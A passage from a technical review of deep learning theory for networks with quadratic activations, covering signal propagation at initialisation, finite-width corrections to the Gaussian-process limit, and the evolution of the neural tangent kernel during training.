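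For the square, χ∥ = 6C_W K and χ⊥ = 4C_W K. The ratio χ⊥/χ∥ is always 2/3, so the two can't both equal 1. At the zero-bias fixed point, χ∥ = 2 and χ⊥ = 4/3. Adding a bias changes the fixed point but not the ratio. Setting C_b = 1/(12C_W) makes χ∥ equal to 1 but χ⊥ equal to 2/3, so nearby inputs merge exponentially fast with depth. For a power z^p, the ratio is p/(2p − 1), which equals 1 only in the linear case. Roberts and colleagues conclude that nonlinear monomials should not be used in deep networks, though they say the problem is milder in shallow ones.

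They trace the difference from tanh to behaviour near zero. A smooth activation has a critical fixed point at K = 0 exactly when σ(0) = 0 and σ′(0) ≠ 0, and the critical weight variance is then 1/σ′(0)². Since tanh(z) is close to z for small z, a weak signal passes through a tanh layer almost unchanged. The square has no linear part, so it makes a weak signal much weaker. The sigmoid and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, also have no critical initialisation, so the cause is not that the square is a polynomial.

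Adding a linear term to the square solves the problem. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) uses the example σ(z) = z + a(z² − 1). If K(x,x) = K(y,y) = 1, the average of σ(z(x))σ(z(y)) is c + 2a²c², where c = K(x,y). At K = 1, both χ∥ and χ⊥ equal C_W(1 + 4a²), so both conditions hold with C_W = 1/(1 + 4a²) and C_b = 2a²/(1 + 4a²). Signals that start below K = 1 approach it, but signals above it still grow. Roberts and colleagues found the same one-sided stability for Swish. Even without the linear term, z² − 1 is critical with C_W = 1/4 and C_b = 1/2. The bias is necessary because without it K = 1 is a fixed point only when C_W = 1/(1 + 2a²), which makes χ∥ and χ⊥ greater than 1.

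### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to rescale every input to the same length. Lee and colleagues do this for all activations because it makes their kernel tables much smaller. With the square activation, it also lets a suitable C_W hold K at its fixed point in an infinitely wide network. Normalising the signal again in each layer also works at finite width, where K would otherwise drift.

Neither step changes the correlations, because c′ = (1 + 2c²)/3 doesn't depend on the signal's size. Centring the activation removes the constant 1/3, but the correlation then follows c′ = c² and goes to 0 instead of 1/2. A pair that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.03 after five layers. Adding a small quadratic term to a linear activation slows the loss of correlation. With a = 0.1 and no bias in the example above, the squared distance between nearby inputs grows by about 2% per layer, compared with 33% for the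 plain square.

Experiments on trained networks show a similar dependence on depth. Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021), in *Sisyphus*, tried to replace every ReLU in image classifiers with a polynomial, because polynomials are much faster to compute on encrypted data. They trained networks of square units one layer at a time to imitate a trained ReLU network. On MNIST, a two-layer perceptron reached 98.2% accuracy, about the same as with ReLU. On CIFAR-10, the 11-layer VGG11 reached 82.2%, against 90.5% for ReLU, and training diverged for VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet32. Forcing the preactivations into a bounded range stabilised training, but the large values partly returned at test time, when the networks relied on stored estimates of the range. ResNet32 then reached only 56.9%, against 91.7% for ReLU. These were convolutional networks of finite width with trained weights, so the infinite-width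 recursion does not describe them exactly, but they failed because of the same runaway growth.

Deep networks without activation functions can still work if their design controls this growth. Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026), in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, use layers that multiply two different linear maps of the input, entry by entry. Squaring is the special case in which the two maps are equal. They normalise the products, multiply each block's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1, and add the result to the block's input. This let them train networks of up to 200 layers. One with 41 million parameters classified 84.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 84.5% for a similar network with standard activations. Adding the input back also gives each block the linear part that the square lacks. Fan and colleagues handle a similar explosion in their networks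 of quadratic neurons by starting training with the quadratic terms switched off.

### Why theory stays at one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, the recursion for c applies only once. The map (1 + 2c²)/3 is one-to-one for c between 0 and 1, so the kernel distinguishes every angle up to a right angle. One layer is also too few for the signal to explode. Theorists can therefore study the plain square activation without adding the normalisation, biases or linear terms that a deep version would need.

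The single matrix S is at least as important a reason. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) explains that a two-layer quadratic network reduces to matrix sensing, the problem of recovering a matrix from linear measurements of it. Each training example gives one such measurement, xᵀSx. Theorists can therefore study the best possible learner with random-matrix theory and follow training with matrix Riccati equations, a well-understood type of differential equation. A second hidden layer makes the output quadratic in the first layer's matrices, so this reduction no longer applies. Ben Arous and colleagues, who analysed how two-layer quadratic networks learn, name more general activations as an immediate next step. They expect networks with many common activations, including ReLU, to learn in several phases, because these activations also have a linear component.

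## Corrections to the random network at finite width

A random network of finite width is not exactly a Gaussian process, and with one hidden layer it is easy to see why. Fix the hidden weights and draw only the output weights. At a single input, the output is then a sum of Gaussian weights with fixed coefficients, so it is exactly Gaussian, with variance

Q = (C_W/m) Σ_j z_j⁴.

Q depends on the hidden weights, so it differs from one random network to the next. Across networks, the output follows a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has more values near zero and more extreme values than a single Gaussian of the same variance. As m grows, Q converges to its mean K, and the mixture approaches the Gaussian of the infinite-width limit.

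The fourth cumulant, E[f⁴] − 3E[f²]², measures how the output f departs from a Gaussian. It is zero for a Gaussian with mean zero and 3 Var(Q) for the finite-width output, which is a mixture of Gaussians with random variance Q. Q is the average of m independent terms C_W z_j⁴. If z_j has variance K₁, Wick's theorem gives each term mean 3C_W K₁² and variance (105 − 9)C_W²K₁⁴ = 96C_W²K₁⁴. Q therefore has mean K = 3C_W K₁² and variance 96C_W²K₁⁴/m, so the excess kurtosis, 3 Var(Q)/K², is 32/m. At a width of 100 this is 0.32.

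Aitken and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the asymptotics of wide networks with polynomial activations*, calculated the fourth moment of the same network directly for a one-dimensional input x and C_W = 1, and found 3(9 + 96/m)x⁸. The kernel K is 3x⁴ in this case, so a Gaussian would have the fourth moment 27x⁸. The remaining 288x⁸/m equals 32K²/m. Their result has no 1/m² term, so for one hidden layer the first-order correction to the fourth moment is exact at every width.

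### What passes from layer to layer

With more hidden layers, the preactivations entering a layer are already non-Gaussian, and the next layer adds to the effect. Yaida tracks this layer by layer. The preactivations of the first hidden layer are exactly Gaussian at any width, because they are linear in Gaussian weights. In every later layer, three quantities describe the distribution up to order 1/m.

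The first is the kernel K of the infinite-width limit, with its usual recursion. The second is a kernel shift Δ, which Yaida calls the self-energy: the true covariance of a unit's preactivations at two inputs is K + Δ/m. The third is the four-point vertex V. It gives the part of a fourth moment that the three Wick pairings leave out, which for one unit at four inputs is

(1/m)[V₍₁₂₎₍₃₄₎ + V₍₁₃₎₍₂₄₎ + V₍₁₄₎₍₂₃₎].

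V₍₁₂₎₍₃₄₎ comes from fluctuations like those of Q above. A hidden layer of m units gives a noisy estimate of the covariance between inputs 1 and 2, and another for inputs 3 and 4. The vertex is m times the covariance of these two estimates. After one hidden layer it equals

V₍₁₂₎₍₃₄₎ = C_W² (E[z₁²z₂²z₃²z₄²] − E[z₁²z₂²] E[z₃²z₄²]),

where z₁ to z₄ are the preactivations of one hidden unit at the four inputs. The first average has 105 pairings and the product has 9, all of which cancel against the first. Yaida writes out the remaining 96 in closed form.

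Units in the same layer also depend on each other, because they receive the same activations from below. Two outputs of the same network are uncorrelated at any width, but their squares at a given input have covariance V/m. If the first output is unusually large in magnitude, the second therefore tends to be large too.

Three quantities suffice at this order because all higher cumulants are of order 1/m² or smaller. For one hidden layer, this follows from the mixture, which makes the output's cumulant of order 2k equal to (2k − 1)!! times the kth cumulant of Q, where (2k − 1)!! is the number of ways to pair 2k objects. Q is an average of m independent terms, so its kth cumulant falls as 1/m^(k−1). The output's sixth cumulant is therefore of order 1/m² and its eighth of order 1/m³.

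In deeper layers the m terms are no longer independent, and Yaida proves the claim by induction. If it holds in one layer, the average of any function of that layer's preactivations is its Gaussian average, plus a term of order 1/m that contains only Δ and V, plus terms of order 1/m². A moment of order 2k in the next layer is a sum over k indices, each running over the m hidden units. In most choices, all the indices differ. A fraction of order 1/m have one coincidence, and a fraction of order 1/m² have two. So at order 1/m, at most two of the k factors can depend on each other, either because their indices coincide or because V links two different units. Such a pair contributes a fourth cumulant multiplied by ordinary covariances, so the sixth and higher cumulants vanish at this order. The proof works for every activation that does not grow exponentially.

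### Growth with depth

For a single input, zero bias and equal widths, the recursions for the square become very short. With v = V/K² and δ = Δ/K,

v′ = 32/3 + 4v and δ′ = 2δ + v.

The constant 32/3, which equals 105/9 − 1, is the noise that each layer adds because it has finitely many units. Noise inherited from earlier layers is multiplied by 4, because each layer doubles a small relative deviation in the signal and so quadruples its variance. For a general power z^p this factor is p². The cube therefore multiplies inherited noise by 9, and it adds 45.2 in each layer.

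ReLU and linear networks pass a relative deviation on unchanged, so the factor is 1 and the noise of each layer simply adds up.

| Layer | v, square | v, ReLU | v, linear | δ, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 53.3 | 10 | 4 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 224 | 15 | 6 | 74.7 |
| 5 | 907 | 20 | 8 | 373 |

For the quadratic activation, v = (32/9)(4^(ℓ−1) − 1) in layer ℓ, which grows exponentially with depth. The excess kurtosis at width m is 3v/m. To keep it from exceeding 1 at the output, a quadratic network needs 32 units per layer with one hidden layer, 160 with two, 672 with three and 2,720 with four. A ReLU network needs 15, 30, 45 and 60 at the same depths. For ReLU and linear networks, the corrections stay small as long as the depth is much smaller than the width. Yaida gives this as the typical condition, but it isn't enough for the quadratic activation.

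The kernel shift is zero in the second layer, where the kernel formula is exact. The variance in the third layer is C_W times the fourth moment of the second-layer preactivations, so it has the same relative excess of 32/(3m). At a width of 100, this makes the third-layer variance 10.7% larger than the infinite-width theory predicts, and by the fifth layer the predicted shift is several times the kernel. ReLU and linear networks have no shift for a single input at any depth, because the mean square of their activations depends only on the variance of the preactivations.

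Yaida's formula also covers unequal widths. With two hidden layers of widths m₁ and m₂, the excess kurtosis of a quadratic network's output is

32(4/m₁ + 1/m₂).

Noise from the first layer counts four times as much as noise from the second, because the second layer amplifies it, so Yaida recommends hidden layers that narrow with depth. With 300 units in total, widths of 200 and 100 give 0.96, equal widths give 1.07, and widths of 100 and 200 give 1.44. For ReLU, the order of the widths makes no difference.

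### How good is the first order?

For a single input, one can also solve the quadratic network exactly. Given the layers below, the preactivations in layer ℓ are independent Gaussians with a common variance Q_ℓ, and

Q_(ℓ+1) = C_W Q_ℓ² A_ℓ,

where A_ℓ is the average of the fourth powers of m independent standard Gaussians. The A_ℓ are independent of each other, so every moment of the output is a product of moments of the A_ℓ. This shows how quickly the expansion in 1/m fails as depth increases. With hidden widths of 100 and 200, the exact fourth moment of the output is 1.94 times its infinite-width value, and the first-order theory gives 1.69. With widths of 30 and 60 the exact ratio is 7.0 and the first-order one 3.3. For a ReLU network with widths of 30 and 60, the two figures are 1.26 and 1.25.

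Yaida tested the theory on sampled networks, with one handwritten digit from MNIST as the only input. For each architecture, Yaida drew a million sets of Gaussian weights and compared the histogram of outputs with the predicted distribution. The networks had either one hidden layer of width m or two of widths m and 2m, with no bias and C_W equal to 1 for linear, 2 for ReLU and 1/3 for quadratic networks. The prediction matched the histograms at least down to these widths:

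| Activation | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 10 |
| ReLU | 30 | 30 |
| Square | 30 | 100 |

These limits are consistent with the recursion. In all six cases, the predicted excess kurtosis at the limiting width is between 0.5 and 1.4. The exact ratios above explain why the square needs about 100 units with two hidden layers, since with 30 units the first-order theory leaves out more than half of the fourth moment.

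The test and the exact solution both used one input. Nica and Ortmann (2026) proved a general theorem for several inputs in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*. They measured the error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The Gaussian approximation has an error of order 1/m, and adding the fourth cumulant reduces it to order 1/m². The theorem holds at any fixed depth and for every reasonably smooth activation that grows no faster than a polynomial, including the square, provided the kernel matrix is invertible in every layer. In the first hidden layer this matrix contains the inner products of the inputs, up to a constant factor, so the theorem applies only to linearly independent inputs, of which there are at most d.

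A large-m theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy at a particular width. With one hidden layer of square units and a single input, the corrected density becomes negative near √3 standard deviations from zero when m is below 8. For ReLU, Nica and Ortmann give an excess kurtosis of 3[(1 + 5/m)^h − 1] after h hidden layers. At m = 100 and h = 8 this is 1.43, against 1.2 from the first-order theory, so even ReLU's additive growth is only approximate in a deep network.

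*Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) compared first-order corrections with sampled networks of GeLU units, a smooth relative of ReLU. The corrected kernels were closer to the sample averages than the infinite-width kernels.

The numbers above also assume Gaussian weights. The infinite-width limit hardly depends on the weight distribution, but *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) points out that non-Gaussian weights contribute their own fourth-cumulant term, also of order 1/m. This effect is large for the quadratic activation. Replacing Gaussian output weights with uniform ones of the same variance lowers the excess kurtosis of a two-layer network from 32/m to 18/m.

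No expansion in 1/m describes the far tails of the output distribution. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) finds that, for wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the log-probability of a large output is clearly not quadratic in the output's size. Quadratic activations give even heavier tails. A single hidden unit with unusually large weights can produce an output of size t by itself, and the probability of this falls only as exp(−c·m^(1/3)·t^(2/3)) for some constant c, whereas a Gaussian tail would fall as exp(−c·t²).

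### Prediction with a finite-width prior

In the infinite-width limit, a Bayesian network without label noise predicts k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y on average. Yaida worked out the first correction to this formula. The result is equivalent, to first order in 1/m, to using the same formula with the kernel K + A/m. For a network with one output,

A(x, x′) = Δ(x, x′) + ½ Σ_μν V₍xx′₎₍μν₎ φ_μ φ_ν − Σ_μν [V₍xμ₎₍x′ν₎ + ½V₍xx′₎₍μν₎] (K⁻¹)_μν,

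where μ and ν run over the training examples and φ = K⁻¹y. The labels enter A through φ, so the effective kernel depends on the task. At infinite width it depends only on the inputs. This is a weak form of feature learning, and it comes entirely from the four-point vertex, because the kernel shift does not depend on the labels.

For a linear network of any depth, the correction to the mean prediction vanishes. V₍₁₂₎₍₃₄₎ is then proportional to K₁₃K₂₄ + K₁₄K₂₃, and inserting this into the formula leaves only two kinds of terms in A, multiples of K and multiples of f̄(x)f̄(x′), where f̄ is the infinite-width prediction. Neither changes a prediction that already passes through all the labels. Yaida therefore used the square to illustrate the method, since its correction is nonzero and its vertex has a closed form. With one hidden layer, Δ is also zero.

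A case with a single training example shows what the correction does. Let C_W = 1/3, and let all inputs have the length at which K stays at 1. If the example has label y, and a test input has correlation c with it in the first hidden layer, the average prediction is

y(1 + 2c²)/3 + (10/(9m)) · y(3 − y²)(1 − c²).

The first term is the Gaussian-process prediction, which is proportional to the label, while the second term is not. At dissimilar inputs, the finite network predicts a larger value than the infinite one if y² is below 3 and a smaller value if y² is above 3. For y = 1, c = 0 and m = 30, the second term raises the prediction from 0.33 to 0.41. At c = 1 the second term is zero, because the network must reproduce its training label.

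Yaida applied the formula to MNIST with one hidden layer of square units, C_b = 0 and C_W = 1/3. For each training set size, Yaida measured accuracy on 10,000 test images and averaged it over ten random choices of the training images. With few training images, accuracy rose and then fell as 1/m increased from zero, so the best network had a finite width. Yaida interprets this as regularisation, meaning that a finite width reduces overfitting, and says that larger experiments would be desirable.

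The experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all the accuracies come from the first-order formula, with 1/m as an adjustable number. Yaida did not sample finite networks from the posterior or train any. The expansion treats n as fixed, but the sums in A run over all pairs of training examples and grow with n. In a linear network, the term with V₍xμ₎₍x′ν₎ equals (n + 1)K(x, x′) when the training inputs are linearly independent. The first-order formula is therefore most reliable when m is much larger than n, and the peak in accuracy may lie outside that range. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs* (2026) partly addresses this problem by bounding the error that a truncated prior causes in the posterior.

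### As many examples as hidden units

Another way to deal with large n is to let n and m grow together, with the ratio α = n/m fixed. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* takes this limit for networks with one hidden layer and an activation whose Gaussian average is zero. In this limit, the random network behaves like a Gaussian process whose kernel is multiplied by a single random number, the average of m squared standard Gaussians. For one input, this would give an excess kurtosis of 6/m, the value for a linear network. The true value is larger for most activations, but the difference matters less when the calculation combines many inputs.

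After training, the random factor settles at a value r that depends on the labels. Without label noise,

r = ½[√((α − 1)² + 4αρ) − (α − 1)], with ρ = yᵀK⁻¹y/n.

If the labels were typical draws from the infinite-width prior, ρ would be about 1, and r would equal 1 at every width. Labels that are smaller relative to the prior give ρ < 1 and r < 1. At α = 1, for example, ρ = 0.5 gives r = 0.71 and ρ = 2 gives r = 1.41. The factor r multiplies the variance of the prediction but doesn't change its mean, so a finite network has a lower expected test error than an infinite one exactly when ρ < 1. The formula matched the test loss of networks with error-function activation on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Among ReLU networks of various depths trained on 100 examples, finite networks did better than the infinite-width prediction only on MNIST with fewer than three hidden layers, where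 ρ was below 1.

This theory cannot produce the accuracy peak that Yaida found, because accuracy depends on the mean prediction, which does not change with width. Yaida's calculation instead uses an uncentred square and small training sets, and the effects that remain in that setting probably disappear when n and m are both large.

The step that needs justification is the treatment of the sum

q = √(C_W/m) Σ_μ u_μ σ(z_μ)

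as a Gaussian variable, where z_μ is a hidden unit's preactivation at training input μ and the u_μ are arbitrary coefficients. For most activations this relies on a central limit theorem for dependent variables. For σ(z) = z + a(z² − 1), the exponent in the characteristic function E[exp(itq)] is quadratic in the Gaussian variables z_μ, so the average has an exact formula. Let G be the covariance matrix of the z_μ, with ones on its diagonal, and set ε = √(C_W/m) and B = I − 2iaεt·diag(u)G. Then

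E[exp(itq)] = det(B)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ε²t² uᵀGB⁻¹u) · exp(−iaεt Σ_μ u_μ).

Expanding the determinant and B⁻¹ in powers of ε produces traces such as Tr[(diag(u)G)^k], each with a factor of order m^(−k/2). If the traces grow no faster than n, every term with k above 2 vanishes when n and m grow together, leaving the characteristic function of a Gaussian with the correct variance. Standard Gaussian inputs satisfy the condition when n is proportional to d and all the u_μ are equal. The condition fails if only one u_μ is nonzero, because q is then a single activation and never becomes Gaussian. The theory assumes that such cases contribute negligibly. Restricting n to be proportional to d also excludes the range of about d² examples, in which quadratic networks can learn the teacher's weights.

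Deeper networks have been harder to treat. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) replace the random covariance matrix of each hidden layer with a Wishart matrix, the sample covariance of a finite set of Gaussian vectors. One number per hidden layer then describes the effect of finite width. They compared the predictions with networks sampled from the true posterior, using up to about ten hidden layers and on the order of a thousand training examples. For error-function networks with 200 units per layer on MNIST, the theory explained 99.9% of the variation in test error. It became less accurate when depth and training set size were both large. For a layer of m units, the diagonal entries of the Wishart matrix have a relative variance of 2/m, but those of the covariance matrix for square units have 32/(3m), and depth amplifies this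 noise. The good results for the error function may therefore not carry over to deep quadratic networks.

More data can weaken finite-width effects. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, add a finite-width correction to the Gaussian process as a fourth-power term. They assume noisy labels, a weak correction and a kernel whose eigenvalues fall as a power law, as they often do for real data. Under these assumptions, the correction loses its influence as n grows, and the learning curve approaches that of the Gaussian process. But if too much of the target lies in the directions with small kernel eigenvalues, the Gaussian-process behaviour becomes unstable and the correction continues to matter.

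## The tangent kernel and how it changes in training

The kernel K and its finite-width corrections describe a random network, but training depends on the tangent kernel Θ. For the two-layer quadratic network, Θ takes only a few lines to derive. As in the definition by Jacot and colleagues, every weight has variance 1 and the scaling factors stand in front:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j v_j z_j(x)², with z_j(x) = w_j·x/√d.

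The derivative of f with respect to v_j is z_j(x)²/√m, and the derivative with respect to the vector w_j is 2v_j z_j(x) x/√(md). Multiplying the derivatives at two inputs x and y and adding them up gives

Θ(x, y) = (1/m) Σ_j [z_j(x)² z_j(y)² + 4v_j² z_j(x) z_j(y) (x·y)/d].

By Wick's theorem the first term averages to [‖x‖²‖y‖² + 2(x·y)²]/d² and the second to 4(x·y)²/d². At infinite width, therefore,

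Θ(x, y) = (1/d²) [‖x‖²‖y‖² + 6(x·y)²].

The mean of Θ has this value at every width, so a finite-width kernel differs from the limit only by random fluctuations. For an input with ‖x‖² = d, Θ(x, x) has mean 7 and variance 320/m, so at a width of 100 its standard deviation across random networks is about 26% of its mean. The corresponding figures are 17% for ReLU and 10% for a linear network.

### What the kernel can learn

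In the infinite-width limit, training adds to the initial output a weighted sum of the functions Θ(x, x_μ), one for each training input. Each of them is a quadratic form in x, so the change in the output is xᵀAx with

A = (1/d²) Σ_μ c_μ (6x_μx_μᵀ + ‖x_μ‖² I)

for some coefficients c_μ. With enough varied examples, A can be any symmetric matrix. The kernel can therefore learn exactly the functions that a quadratic network of width d or more can compute, and it can fit arbitrary labels on at most d(d+1)/2 examples.

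When fewer examples leave several matrices possible, the kernel selects the one with the smallest norm. Write A = αI + B, where B has trace zero. The squared norm is then

d² [‖B‖²/6 + α²d/(d + 6)],

where ‖B‖² is the sum of the squared entries of B. This norm takes no account of rank, so the kernel cannot benefit from a teacher with few hidden units.

Training with this kernel also reduces the error in different components at very different rates. With many standard Gaussian inputs, the error in the αI part, which multiplies ‖x‖², shrinks at the rate n(d + 2)(d + 6)/d², and the error in every other component shrinks at the rate 12n/d². The ratio of these rates is 16 for d = 10 and about 900 for d = 100. The step size in gradient descent must be small enough to keep the fastest component stable, so gradient descent learns the other components slowly when d is large.

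### Measuring the change

At finite width, Θ moves during training. With the squared error, the chain rule gives

dΘ(x, y)/dt = −Σ_μ O₃(x, y, x_μ) (f(x_μ) − y_μ), with O₃(x, y, x_μ) = Σ_p ∂_pΘ(x, y) ∂_p f(x_μ),

where ∂_p is the derivative with respect to parameter p. O₃ changes in turn at a rate that depends on a similar quantity O₄, and so on without end. Each of these quantities is a sum of products of derivatives of f in which every parameter index appears twice.

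Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, call the average of such a product over random initialisations a correlation function. The name C_(k,r) stands for a correlation function with k factors of f and r pairs of derivatives. The average tangent kernel is C₂,₁, and

C₄,₂ = Σ_pq E[∂_p∂_q f(x₁) ∂_p f(x₂) ∂_q f(x₃) f(x₄)]

appears when one averages the rate of change of Θ.

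The rule of Dyer and Gur-Ari gives an upper bound on the size of any correlation function from a drawing. One draws a point for each of the k factors and joins two points if their factors share a derivative index. The connected groups of points are the clusters. If n_e clusters have an even number of points and n_o have an odd number, then

C = O(m^(n_e + (n_o − k)/2)).

The average tangent kernel has two joined points, so n_e = 1, n_o = 0 and k = 2, and the exponent is 0. In C₄,₂, the factor with two derivatives is linked to two others, and the undifferentiated f is linked to none. This gives one cluster of three points and one of a single point, so the exponent is (2 − 4)/2 = −1, and the average kernel changes at a rate of order 1/m. Higher time derivatives of Θ obey the same bound. If the expansion in time can be done before taking the wide limit, the total change at any fixed training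 time is also of order 1/m. Jacot and colleagues had a weaker bound of order 1/√m.

The two-layer quadratic network with one-dimensional input allows a direct check. At x = 1 the output is f = (1/√m) Σ_i V_i U_i². Three kinds of second derivative could contribute to C₄,₂:

- Two derivatives with respect to the same U_i give the product 2V_i · (2V_iU_i)² = 8V_i³U_i².
- One derivative with respect to U_i and one with respect to V_i give 2U_i · 2V_iU_i · U_i² = 4V_iU_i⁴. The sum contains this product twice, once for each order of the indices.
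- Two derivatives with respect to V_i give zero.

Multiplying by the remaining factor f and averaging gives E[8V⁴U⁴ + 8V²U⁶] = 72 + 120 = 192 for each unit. Summing over the m units and including the prefactor 1/m² gives C₄,₂ = 192/m, in agreement with the rule. Aitken and Gur-Ari give 132/m for this example because they count the mixed derivative once, as 72 + 60, but this does not change the power of m.

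### How far the kernel moves

Dyer and Gur-Ari also derived the leading correction to training itself. At order 1/m one can treat O₄ as constant and drop everything beyond it, which gives

Θ(t) − Θ(0) = −∫ O₃ e(t′) dt′ + ∫∫ O₄ e(t′) e(t″) dt″ dt′.

The integrals run over 0 < t″ < t′ < t. O₃ and O₄ take their initial values, and e is the error as it evolves at infinite width. With several training examples, each integral also includes a sum over them.

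For the quadratic network and one example with ‖x‖² = d and label y, both terms are easy to evaluate. The initial output has variance 3, the error decays as e^(−7t), and O₄ has mean 960/m. On average, training changes Θ(x, x) by

(9.8y² − 25.5)/m.

The kernel shrinks if y² is below 2.6 and grows if y² is above 2.6. For m = 100 and y = 1, it shrinks by 0.16 on average from a starting value of 7, or about 2%. For y = 3, it grows by 0.63 on average, or 9%.

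The rule gives only the power of m. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* supplies diagrams that also give the coefficients at order 1/m, for any depth and activation. It proves that the average of Θ(x, x) has no finite-width correction at all when σ(λz) = λσ(z) for every positive λ, as for ReLU. The square does not satisfy this condition, and its kernel has a correction with two or more hidden layers. With two hidden layers of width m and a single input with ‖x‖² = d, the average of Θ(x, x) is exactly 111 + 1344/m, which is 12% above the infinite-width limit when m = 100.

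### Why the rule holds for polynomial activations

Dyer and Gur-Ari stated the rule as a conjecture and proved it for linear networks, networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, and ReLU networks evaluated at a single input. Aitken and Gur-Ari proved it for networks of any depth with polynomial activations, including the square.

If the activation is a polynomial, the output is a finite sum of products of Gaussian weights, and Wick's theorem expresses every correlation function as a sum over pairings of these weights. The proof then has three steps.

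1. A repeated derivative index acts like a pairing. Summing (∂U_j/∂U_i)(∂U_k/∂U_i) over i gives 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise, which is also the value of E[U_jU_k]. Derivatives therefore only restrict which pairings count, apart from constants that do not depend on m.
2. Take one pairing and join two of the k factors whenever it matches a weight from one with a weight from the other. If the result has N connected groups, the pairing contributes at most order m^(N − k/2). To see this, build the pairing up one matched pair at a time. A pair within a group leaves the order unchanged, because any new sum over hidden units cancels against the factor 1/m. A pair that connects two groups forces two separate sums to use the same unit, which costs a factor 1/m.
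3. Each factor of f contains exactly one output weight. Matching the output weights joins the factors two by two, so every group has an even number of members. An even cluster can form a group of its own, but an odd cluster must merge with another odd one. Hence N is at most n_e + n_o/2, which gives the rule.

The theorem does not cover tanh and the sigmoid because they are not polynomials, though it does cover their Taylor series cut off at any finite order. For tanh, the sigmoid and ReLU, the evidence is numerical.

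### The exception for ReLU

Aitken and Gur-Ari tested the rule on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192. They averaged each correlation function over 1,000 random initialisations and fitted a power of m to the results. The table lists the fitted exponents for some of these functions. C₄,₃ contains a third derivative of f multiplied by three first derivatives, and C₆,₄ is the average of a product of two triples like the one in C₄,₂.

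| Correlation function | Rule | tanh | softplus | ReLU | linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₂,₁ (average tangent kernel) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C₄,₂ | −1 | −1.03 | −1.02 | −1.01 | −1.02 |
| C₄,₃ | −1 | −0.99 | −1.01 | −2.00 | −2.03 |
| C₆,₄ | −2 | −1.96 | −1.99 | −1.99 | −2.00 |

The bound holds in every case up to small fitting errors. For C₄,₃ it is tight with tanh, softplus and the sigmoid (fitted exponent −1.01), but C₄,₃ falls off faster, as 1/m², for ReLU, linear networks and the piecewise-linear "hard" sigmoid.

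Aitken and Gur-Ari trace the difference to repeated derivatives with respect to weights of the same layer. The second such derivative is zero in a linear network, and also for a piecewise-linear activation except at its kinks. For z² it is not zero, and these terms are the largest. In a two-hidden-layer network with one-dimensional input, C₄,₃ at x = 1 is exactly 6/m² for the linear activation, while for the square just one of the many terms contributes 64/m. Aitken and Gur-Ari print 1/m² for the linear case, which counts only one of the six orders of the three derivatives. With one hidden layer, the square gives 72/m and the linear network gives zero.

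The quadratic network is therefore a good guide to smooth activations here but a poor one to ReLU. The ReLU exception matters less for training than it might seem, because O₄ also contains products of second derivatives, which remain of order 1/m for ReLU. Andreassen and Dyer (2020), in *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended the rule to convolutional networks and networks with skip connections. They measured the kernel's initial rate of change in such networks with one or three hidden layers, and found that it fell as m to the power −0.96 to −1.00 for tanh and −0.98 to −1.08 for ReLU.

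### The degree of the network in its parameters

The network output Σ_j a_j(w_j·x)² is a polynomial in the weights as well as in the input. Its degree in the weights is three, one from a_j and two from w_j, so its Taylor expansion in the weights around any starting point is exact at third order. If the output weights a_j stay fixed, the degree is two, the second derivatives with respect to w_j are constant in w_j, and one step of gradient descent changes the output by an amount exactly quadratic in the step size η.

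"Quadratic" has two meanings in this literature. A network with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation is quadratic in its input, while the "quadratic models" in several papers on training are quadratic in their parameters. A model can have either property without the other.

| Two-layer model | In the input | In the trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear network | linear | quadratic |
| Square activation, output weights fixed | quadratic | quadratic |
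| Square activation, all weights trained | quadratic | cubic |
| ReLU network | piecewise linear | piecewise quadratic |
| Second-order Taylor model of a ReLU network | piecewise linear | quadratic |

A quadratic-activation network with one hidden layer is a quadratic model only when its output weights are fixed. The degree grows quickly with depth, and with two hidden layers the output is a polynomial of degree seven in the weights.

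### Large step sizes and the catapult

The 1/m bounds hold for a fixed training time, or a fixed number of steps, as the width grows. They can fail after about log m steps if the step size η is large. A linear model with kernel eigenvalue λ multiplies its error by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it diverges when η exceeds 2/λ. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that real networks can still train successfully with larger steps. The loss first rises sharply, the top eigenvalue of the tangent kernel falls, and training then converges. They named this the catapult mechanism.

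The quadratic network with fixed output weights shows the mechanism exactly. Let half of the v_j be +1 and half −1, and train on one example with ‖x‖² = d and label 0. Write f and Θ for the output and the tangent kernel at that example. One step multiplies z_j by 1 − 2ηf v_j/√m, and it follows that

f_(t+1) = f_t (1 − ηΘ_t + 4η²f_t²/m),

Θ_(t+1) = Θ_t + (4ηf_t²/m)(ηΘ_t − 4).

These equations are exact. Lewkowycz and colleagues derived the same pair, with f²/m in place of 4f²/m, for a two-layer linear network trained on one example. The two pairs have the same form because the product of two weights is a difference of squares, uv = ¼(u + v)² − ¼(u − v)².

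The step size determines which of three things happens in a wide network.

- Below η = 2/Θ₀, the output shrinks at every step and the kernel hardly moves. This is lazy training.
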